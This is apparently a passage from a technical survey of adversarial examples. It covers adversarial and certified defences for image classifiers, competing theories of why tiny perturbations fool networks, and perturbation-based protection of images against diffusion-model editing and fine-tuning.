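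Adversarial training also takes much more computation. With seven PGD steps, each training step takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the usual work. The networks also need to be larger, because the decision boundary has to keep every permitted perturbation of each training image on the correct side, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD perturbations, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

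Longer training doesn't always help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell significantly as training continued. More training images can counter overfitting. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the dataset's own 50,000 training images.

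### Proving that no adversarial image exists

Certified defences replace the search with a proof. One approach computes limits on each logit that hold for every permitted perturbation. If the correct class's logit can't fall below 2.0 and no other logit can rise above 1.5, then no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class. If the limits overlap, the image may still be robust, but the method can't prove it. Certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and proven robust, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

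In 2020, Croce and Hein reported lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of one MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The lower bound was its certified accuracy, 93.32%, and the upper bound was its accuracy under AutoAttack, 93.96%, so at most 0.64% of the test images remained undecided. It was the most robust MNIST network in their comparison, but they noted that certified defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations.

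## Why such small perturbations are enough

Researchers largely agree on how to compute adversarial perturbations, but not on why such small ones work. An explanation has to account for why computed changes succeed where much larger random noise fails, why a change computed on one network often works on another trained on different images, and why adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

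In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial images to the rational numbers, which are so rare that a random draw never finds one, yet lie arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn this comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational one wrong. Random testing would never reveal an error, although there are errors next to every test point. Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy's group suspected that deep networks are extremely nonlinear.

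### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. An ordinary image file stores colour values in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a change smaller than one step shouldn't affect the predicted class. But in a linear classifier, thousands of these tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output if each has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by. The researchers argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers keep them close to linear to make training easier. Many networks use ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero. Even when a network uses units with an S-shaped response curve, developers tune it so that the units mostly stay in the nearly straight part of the curve.

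"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave too linearly. Its main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made deep networks misclassify images even though it relies on a linear approximation. The linear argument also explains why softmax classifiers without hidden layers are vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin object that a larger image increases the score as well as the effect of the perturbation. Replacing each pixel with four identical pixels of the same weight quadruples the effect of a fixed change per pixel, but it also quadruples the score that the change has to overcome. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify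 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

So having more pixels doesn't by itself make a linear classifier easier to fool. The linear argument still explains why a computed change has so much more effect than random noise of the same size, because that advantage grows with the number of pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial images. They trained a linear classifier on two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. Moving an image to the decision boundary therefore turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

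Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how close to linear neural networks are between an image and its FGSM version. Their algorithm finds every linear region of a ReLU network that a straight line crosses. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, so the network was not linear over the whole step. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as lines in random directions. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so there were many exceptions.

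Crossing many regions would matter little if the slope were nearly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption, and they are right if the explanation requires the whole gradient to stay constant. But FGSM works as long as the loss keeps rising along one line, and the 250% figure also includes changes in all the other directions.

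Their comparison of training methods is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. In networks trained to resist adversarial images, the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer regions, so the more robust networks were more linear. This makes sense if vulnerability depends on the slope, since a linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the images

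Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that photographs vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its decision boundary along a direction of low variation without misclassifying any more photographs, even though the boundary then passes very close to them.

Suppose each image has only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and the second varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical image. Another classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 20x_2$. The $20x_2$ term has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it almost never changes the predicted class, but it reduces the typical distance to the boundary to $1/\sqrt{1 + 20^2}$, or about 0.05. The second classifier is almost as accurate as the first on ordinary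 images, but a perturbation about one-twentieth the size can change its prediction.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closest average image. They show that the tilt can make adversarial changes arbitrarily small without affecting accuracy. In their experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights) produced a classifier close to the nearest-centroid one, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit by tilting. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' tests of linear MNIST classifiers, where a stronger penalty moved the boundary away from the images but greatly reduced accuracy.

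The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Tilting caused by overfitting also doesn't obviously explain why a perturbation would fool a second network trained on different images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites a 2019 finding that some adversarial images remain within the normal variation of the data, so they don't all lie in directions where photographs hardly vary.

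### A proof for random convolutional networks

Another possible explanation is the number of dimensions. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study networks with random weights that compute a single number $H(x)$ from an image and predict one of two classes from its sign. They prove that if no pixel value is larger than 1, a single gradient step whose length doesn't grow with the size of the image changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%.

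If most pixel values are well away from zero, the length of the image itself grows with the square root of the number of values $n$. The step is then a constant times $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. The proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is small: $|H(x)| \le a$ for some constant $a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla H(x)\|_2 \ge C$ for some constant $C$.
3. The gradient is stable: anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, it differs from the gradient at the image by at most $C/3$.

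The second and third parts together imply that the gradient's length is at least $2C/3$ everywhere in that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a$$

which is enough to push it past zero. With $a = 1$ and $C = 2$, for example, a path of length 1 changes the output by at least 1.33, while the output was at most 1 away from zero. This sketch assumes that the attacker keeps following the gradient as it changes, and the full proof extends the result to a single step.

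Image size matters mainly in the third part. There, Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. Two stay constant, and the third depends on the gradient's largest entry. In a large image no single value has much influence on the output, so this third factor shrinks towards zero as the image grows.

No proof could guarantee that a much shorter step reaches the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with random weights of typical size 1, the score usually has magnitude about $\|x\|_2$, and the weight vector has length about $\sqrt{n}$. The distance to the boundary is the score's magnitude divided by this length, or about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$.

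That quantity is the root mean square of the pixel values, so it never exceeds 1 on a scale of 0 to 1, whatever the image size. Carlini and Wagner's smallest changes for trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks also had average lengths below 1. The agreement is only rough because the theorem doesn't specify its constant.

The theorem is hard to apply to real classifiers mainly because it covers random networks, which are untrained. Training pushes the outputs for different classes apart, which undermines the first part of the proof, and it also changes the gradients. The proof also assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU.

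The number of channels, or values at each position, also can't increase much from one layer to the next, and it has to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. This minimum applies to the input too, but a colour photograph has three channels however large it is. An earlier proof for convolutional networks had no limit on width, but it needed larger perturbations and gave no way to find them.

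### What happens when real images get larger

Other theorems apply to every possible classifier, trained or not. They use the fact that in a box with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that fills half of the box. For images with values between 0 and 1, the share of the box at an L2 distance of more than $\epsilon$ from such a set is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$. When $\epsilon$ is 2, this bound is about 3.5 in a million. By comparison, opposite corners of the box are 55 apart for CIFAR-10 images and 388 apart for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

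Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 to argue that adversarial images are inevitable. If a classifier assigns less than half of the box to a class, nearly every point assigned to that class is close to a point assigned to another. This conclusion applies to real images only if they are spread out over the box. Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist if the images of each class occupy a part of the box whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, and the classes are far enough apart.

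Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that condition on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. They computed the volume of the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about $10^{-1067}$. With volumes this small, Shafahi's formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial image, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

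The volumes are uncertain. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had too few images, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered each one to get at least 30,000 per class. The altered copies may not cover the full range of possible seed photographs. Even if the volumes are right, a robust classifier also needs enough distance between the classes, and nobody has a practical way to check this for real photographs. No one has therefore shown that adversarial images are avoidable, though they may be in principle.

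The group then trained 192 networks to see what happens in practice. They reduced the same large images to four sizes and trained separate networks at each size, using four architectures with and without defences. For each network, they measured how large a change was enough to change the predicted class of 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest image sizes, converted from mean squared error. The typical change is the root mean square, in steps of 1/255.

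| Images | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.59 | 1.68 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food | 4.53 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Pictures from generators | 2.15 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The larger images have 39 times as many values. If they behaved like the enlarged digits in Tanay and Griffin's test, the change per value would have stayed the same. Under the theorem for random networks, the L2 length would have stayed the same and the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. The measured change per value fell by a factor between these two predictions: 2.4 for food, 3.9 for seeds and 4.8 for the generators' pictures. It fell further for some networks without defences, including by a factor of more than 11 for a ResNet-50 that had to identify which generator made a picture.

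One likely reason the digits gave a different result is that Tanay and Griffin enlarged them by interpolation, which adds pixels but no new detail. A large photograph contains fine detail that a small one lacks, and a network can learn to rely on it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect is strongest for the generators' pictures because that task depends on weaker cues.

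The number of values the network receives can't be the whole cause either. One of the four architectures resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, and it too became easier to fool as the original images got larger.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations change something that really does help to identify the class, but that people don't see. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

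$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has applied the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it, because the training loss doesn't distinguish between fragile and robust features.

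A feature can predict an image's class reliably and still be reversed by a tiny perturbation. Suppose every image of class A contains a faint pattern that raises half of its 3,072 values by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, while class B has the reverse. The feature is the average of all the values after flipping the sign of those that class A's pattern lowers, so it is about $+0.01$ for A and $-0.01$ for B. If the rest of the image varies independently by about 0.1 per value, the average varies by only $0.1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.002. The feature therefore identifies the class almost every time, even though the pattern is too faint to see. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can move the feature by the same amount, from $+0.01$ to $-0.021$, which is well into the range for class B.

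Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain such features by training a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Take each training image and choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Use an ordinary network to compute a small perturbation that makes it predict the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, although a person still sees the original one.
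4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Suppose the fixed rule relabels cats as deer and deer as dogs. A network that learned from the visible content would then classify an ordinary photograph of a deer as a dog. The second network can classify it as a deer only if it learned something from the perturbations on the cat pictures that also occurs in real deer photographs. Ilyas and colleagues report good accuracy on the ordinary test images. If the perturbations were specific to the first network, the second would have learned nothing from them that applied to unperturbed photographs.

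This also gives a reason for transfer, since networks with similar training images are likely to learn similar fragile features.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had nearly the same values for both images. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

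Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They confirmed that a network can learn from relabelled images, but their second result was much weaker than the original. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the adjusted images gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They argue that the adjusted images still contain fragile features.

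Their main objection is that some adversarial images don't use predictive features at all. They call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such images exist, because another researcher had constructed some. A network trained on those images with their new labels did not work on ordinary images.

Crawford and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two kinds apart. They trained a network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, then perturbed test images by up to 16/255 towards random target classes. When they altered the perturbed images in the same ways, 95.1% were still classified as the target. They also computed perturbations designed not to fool a group of similarly trained networks. After the same alterations, only 3.9% of those images were still classified as the target, and 85.7%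 returned to their original class.

To see how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, researchers compared the outputs of four other networks, trained identically from different random starting weights, on each image before and after perturbation. A perturbation counted as a bug if it barely changed these outputs. A sizeable share of perturbations were bugs at small budgets, while most changed the shared features at larger ones. Adversarial training protected strongly against bugs, and on CIFAR-10 perturbations did not change the predictive features much until the budget reached about 32/255.

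This measure treats a feature as real only if other networks respond to it, so a predictive feature that just one network learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Their results still make it unlikely that fragile features explain the very smallest perturbations, which were the least likely to affect other networks.

### Class regions that fill most of the image space

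In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose that networks assign far too many images to each class. If the images a network classifies as "cat" are spread through nearly the whole image space, any photograph of a dog will be close to some of them.

They define a class region as all the inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise, with each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly step up the gradient of the class's log-probability, clip the values to the valid range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. The result usually still looks like noise. They collected up to a million such images and measured how many directions they vary in:

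$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 3. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 4 and 1, $d$ is $25/17$, or about 1.5.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For actual photographs of one class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had class regions of more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while photographs had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. Its region for a string of meaningless letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a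 bedroom".

The comparison with photographs is slightly uneven, because the photographs people have taken are a much smaller set than the images people would call cats. A person would still recognise a cat after a slight change to any of the 3,072 values, so the larger set also extends in every direction. The samples also begin as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to raise the network's probability to 0.9, the samples remain almost identical to that noise, and $d$ will be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. A high value may therefore mostly indicate that the region is close to every starting point, which still has to be explained.

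Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model in which a class region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds $1/6$ to its expected squared distance from a random point. In their simulation with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. In this model, then, more dimensions bring a region closer, but not close enough to explain adversarial perturbations.

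They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the best. Those regions were also farther away, both from the noise where the search started and from real photographs. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the smallest regions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar relationship on ImageNet.

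The relationship is loose. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had regions of between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, so its largest region had nearly as many dimensions as those of a network with no robustness. Part of the correlation may also come from the confidence threshold of 0.9. Robust networks are less confident, so this threshold selects a smaller and more unusual set of inputs for them than for ordinary networks. The sampling method also varied, because the search sometimes needed added noise or momentum to succeed on the more robust networks.

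Even a perfect correlation across 18 networks couldn't show that large class regions cause vulnerability. Adversarial training might shrink the regions and raise robust accuracy as two separate effects, or pushing the boundary away from the training images might itself shrink the regions. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions. A better test would be to shrink the regions without using adversarial images, then measure robust accuracy.

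### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network. The faint pattern in the invented example is a predictive but fragile feature. It works because thousands of tiny contributions add up, which requires many dimensions. Photographs hardly vary along it compared with their visible content, so a classifier that relies on it has a tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's sense. If the network relies on similar patterns for every class, every image will also be close to every class's region.

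Daniely and Mehalel's theorem applies to untrained networks, so small perturbations can exist without any predictive features. But the relabelling experiment shows that perturbations of trained networks contain information about real classes, which random weights and high dimension can't explain. A second network trained on perturbations computed from an untrained network should learn nothing about real photographs, and running the relabelling experiment with those perturbations would test this.

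The explanations also differ on whether perturbations should transfer to other networks. They should if the cause is fragile features that the networks share, but not if it is blind spots or overfitted boundaries. Both kinds of perturbation occur, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the balance between them depends on the perturbation budget. This would help explain why minimal perturbations transfer poorly and larger ones transfer better.

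The explanations also have different implications for defences. If excessive linearity were the cause, less linear networks should be more robust, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found the reverse. If the number of pixels mattered most, the main defence would be to use smaller images, but networks for 64 by 64 images were still easy to fool. If fragile features are the main cause, a robust network has to ignore information that helps it classify ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, which is consistent with this, but the reason could also be that current training methods are poor at finding networks that are both accurate and robust.

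## Using the same method against image generators

An image generator produces pictures instead of sorting them into classes, so a perturbation has no decision boundary to cross. The gradient methods still apply, because a generator's loss also has a gradient for every pixel value. Here, the picture's owner usually computes the perturbation and adds it before publishing, to hinder anyone who later feeds the picture to a generator.

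### How latent diffusion models make and edit pictures

Most of this work concerns latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. An encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code. During training, the developer adds random Gaussian noise to the codes of many images, and a denoising network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from a code of pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. A decoder then turns the final code into an image. The denoising network also takes a text prompt as input at every step, which steers the result. To edit an existing image, the model starts from that image's code with noise added.

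Let $\text{Enc}(x)$ be the latent code of image $x$ and $\epsilon_0$ the random noise. The time step $s$ sets the amount of noise through a number $a_s$ between 0 and 1, which falls as $s$ grows. The noisy code is

$$h_s = \sqrt{a_s}\;\text{Enc}(x) + \sqrt{1-a_s}\;\epsilon_0$$

People protect their pictures for different reasons. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) consider someone who downloads a photograph and alters it. Their example is a picture of two men watching tennis that a model turns into a wedding photograph. They accept that a skilled person could make the same edit by hand, so they aim only to make such edits harder. Artists also worry about imitations of their style, and private individuals about fake photographs of themselves.

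Someone can edit a picture with a ready-made model using just that picture and a prompt, without changing the model's weights. To imitate a person or style, they can instead fine-tune the model, training it further on a few pictures so that it can produce new ones of that person or in that style. DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, changes the model's weights. Textual Inversion keeps the weights fixed and learns only a vector for an invented word that stands for the subject.

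If an editor uses a ready-made model, the image's owner may be able to compute the perturbation on the same weights. With DreamBooth, the final weights don't exist yet when the owner computes the perturbation, and they will partly depend on it.

### Raising the denoising loss

The owner still limits the change with an L-infinity budget, computes a gradient with respect to the pixels and runs projected gradient descent (PGD). Only the classification loss needs a replacement. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, replace it with the loss the diffusion model was trained to lower, the denoising loss:

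$$L_{\text{den}}(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\epsilon_0}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_0 - \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(h_s, s)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the denoising network's prediction of the noise. Their method, AdvDM, looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{den}}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

Suppose a latent code has only one entry, 2.0, and $a_s$ is 0.64. With noise of 0.5, the noisy code is $0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.9$. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the squared error is 0.01, and subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimated original code of $(1.9 - 0.24)/0.8 = 2.075$. Now suppose a perturbation moves the original code to 2.1 and, with the same noise, makes the network predict 0.1. The squared error rises to 0.16, and the estimated code is 2.4, which is 0.3 away from the perturbed code of 2.1.

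The loss is an average over all time steps and all possible noise, which nobody can compute exactly. AdvDM therefore samples a new time step and new noise for each gradient step, much as expectation over transformation does for randomised classifiers. Liang and colleagues normally used 40 signed steps of 1/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, which took about six seconds per image. A thousand steps disrupted the imitations somewhat more but took nearly three minutes.

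The stated justification for the method is that it makes the picture improbable according to the model. The model's probability $p_\theta(x)$ is too hard to compute, but the denoising loss used in training comes from an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta(x)$. As with cross-entropy, raising the bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity it bounds also rises, so a picture could have a high denoising loss while the model still finds it fairly probable. With a classifier, though, the attacker can check whether the predicted class has changed.

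### Aiming for a chosen latent code

Salman and colleagues' method, known as PhotoGuard, has two versions. The encoder attack ignores the denoising network and moves the picture's latent code towards a chosen target code $h_{\text{target}}$, such as that of a plain grey image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\|\text{Enc}(x+\delta) - h_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

This resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, but the target is a point in the space of codes instead of a class. Moving the image's code halfway to that point may already spoil an edit, or may have no visible effect. Salman and colleagues also expect the model to keep following the prompt. When asked for a wedding, it still draws two men in wedding suits, but with visible flaws.

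Their diffusion attack instead aims at the final picture. If $f$ is the whole editing process and $x_{\text{target}}$ is a chosen output, such as a grey image, the owner looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

The full gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which used more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has. The gradient was therefore computed through only a few steps.

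Salman and colleagues measured the disruption by comparing 60 edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals. The structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.75 when they added only random noise, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. The diffusion attack also made the edited pictures match their prompts less well. Both attacks changed the edits more than random noise did, but an edit of a protected picture can differ greatly from the edit of the original and still be usable.

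Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine the denoising loss with an encoder target. With $y$ as a target picture and $w$ as a weight, they look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \Big(w\,L_{\text{den}}(\theta, x+\delta) - \big\|\text{Enc}(y) - \text{Enc}(x+\delta)\big\|_2\Big)$$

The first term pushes the picture away from what the denoising network can handle, and the second pulls its code towards the code of $y$. A black picture was the weakest of four targets, and high-contrast pictures were the strongest.

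Liang and Wu tested the combination on Van Gogh paintings with a budget of 17/255. The table gives precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the training paintings, so a low value means strong protection. In the "cropped" columns, the imitator first trimmed and resized the protected paintings.

| What the perturbation changes | Textual Inversion | Textual Inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
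|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Latent code only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoising loss only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both, default weight | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The denoising loss works best against Textual Inversion, which leaves the denoising network unchanged. It gave no protection against DreamBooth with cropping. The encoder target did better there, probably because DreamBooth retrains the denoising network but not the encoder. Combining the two gave the best result of the three in only one column and the worst in another. Liang and Wu suggest that the two terms may interfere with each other. Each figure comes from a small set of images generated in imitation of one painter, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

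### Planning for fine-tuning

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, include the fine-tuning in the objective itself. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the photographs of one person that an imitator will collect. For each of them, the owner looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{den}}(\theta^*, x_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{\text{DB}}(\theta, x_j + \delta_j)$$

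DreamBooth's training loss, $L_{\text{DB}}$, is the denoising loss on the photographs plus a term that keeps the model able to draw other people. After training on the perturbed photographs, the imitator's model should do badly on the originals.

In adversarial training, the developer chooses weights that withstand the worst perturbation. Here the order is reversed, because the owner must choose a perturbation that still works after someone has trained weights on it. Solving this exactly would mean repeating the whole fine-tuning for every small change to the pixels. Le and colleagues instead alternate between a surrogate model and the perturbation:

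1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on unperturbed photographs of the person.
2. Run PGD on the photographs to be published, raising the copy's denoising loss.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs, then return to the first step.

The second step raises the loss on the perturbed photographs, but the stated objective concerns the originals, so the procedure optimizes only a proxy for that objective.

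In the main test, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four photographs per person for 50 people. A face detector found no face in 7% of the generated pictures when the photographs were unprotected, and in 63% when they were protected. A simpler version with a fixed surrogate reached 56%, and on a second collection of faces it did slightly better than the version that updates the surrogate (34% against 31%). Updating the surrogate therefore helped less than one would expect from the objective. Versions that pulled each photograph towards a target image had almost no effect.

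Le and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge sets of six generated pictures. On average, 4.72 of the six had good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The average number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16, so about one in five pictures still did so with protection.

### Success without a boundary

A loss above $\log K$ guarantees that a classifier's prediction is wrong, but no value of the denoising loss guarantees a useless picture. In the one-number example, the estimated code moves smoothly from 2.075 to 2.4 as the error grows, with no point where the result switches from right to wrong. The smallest sufficient perturbation also has no exact meaning until someone decides how bad a picture must be.

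Le and colleagues say that no single measure covers every kind of success, because a protection can make the pictures ugly, remove the person from them or give the person somebody else's face. In one of their tests, the imitator used an unexpected description during fine-tuning. The face detector then failed on only 7% of the pictures, the same as without protection, which on its own would suggest that the protection had failed. But the detected faces were much less like the real person than in any of the usual tests.

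A larger budget improves protection gradually. Liang and colleagues measured this for AdvDM with 100 photographs of aeroplanes. They report precision and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is higher when the sets differ more.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
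| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

The smallest perturbation, 2/255, cuts precision by more than half but barely changes FID, so whether it works depends on the measure used.

FID values from different studies aren't comparable either. For the Van Gogh paintings, Liang and Wu report an FID of 238 for Textual Inversion with no perturbation, which is as high as AdvDM's value at 32/255. FID depends on the kind of image, and it tends to be higher when a test uses few images.

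### When protected pictures are easier to edit

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures, then compared how well the results matched the prompt. Besides PhotoGuard and Mist, they tested Glaze, a tool for artists that shifts an artwork's features towards an unrelated style.

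For ordinary photographs, they made new prompts by changing the original captions. A photograph of a young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin might get a close prompt, such as "A young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house", or a distant one, such as "Two cats lounging on a couch". They also asked the model to redraw photographs and paintings in other styles. Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each result matched its prompt. The table shows how often the edit of the protected picture scored at least as high as the edit of the original.

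| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, distant prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, photograph redrawn in an art style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, painting redrawn in another style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, painting redrawn in another style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection made no difference and ties were rare, each figure would be about 50%, so the figures near 54% are better evidence of no effect on the prompt match than of help to the editor. The 77.5% for redrawn photographs shows a larger effect. If protection had stopped the model from following prompts, the figures would be far below 50%, and none of the ten is.

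Tang and colleagues attribute the result to how diffusion models treat noise. These models tend to keep the clean parts of a picture and replace the noisy parts with new content that follows the prompt. A perturbation makes the latent code look noisier, so the prompt has more influence. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The average prompt match again rose in every setting.

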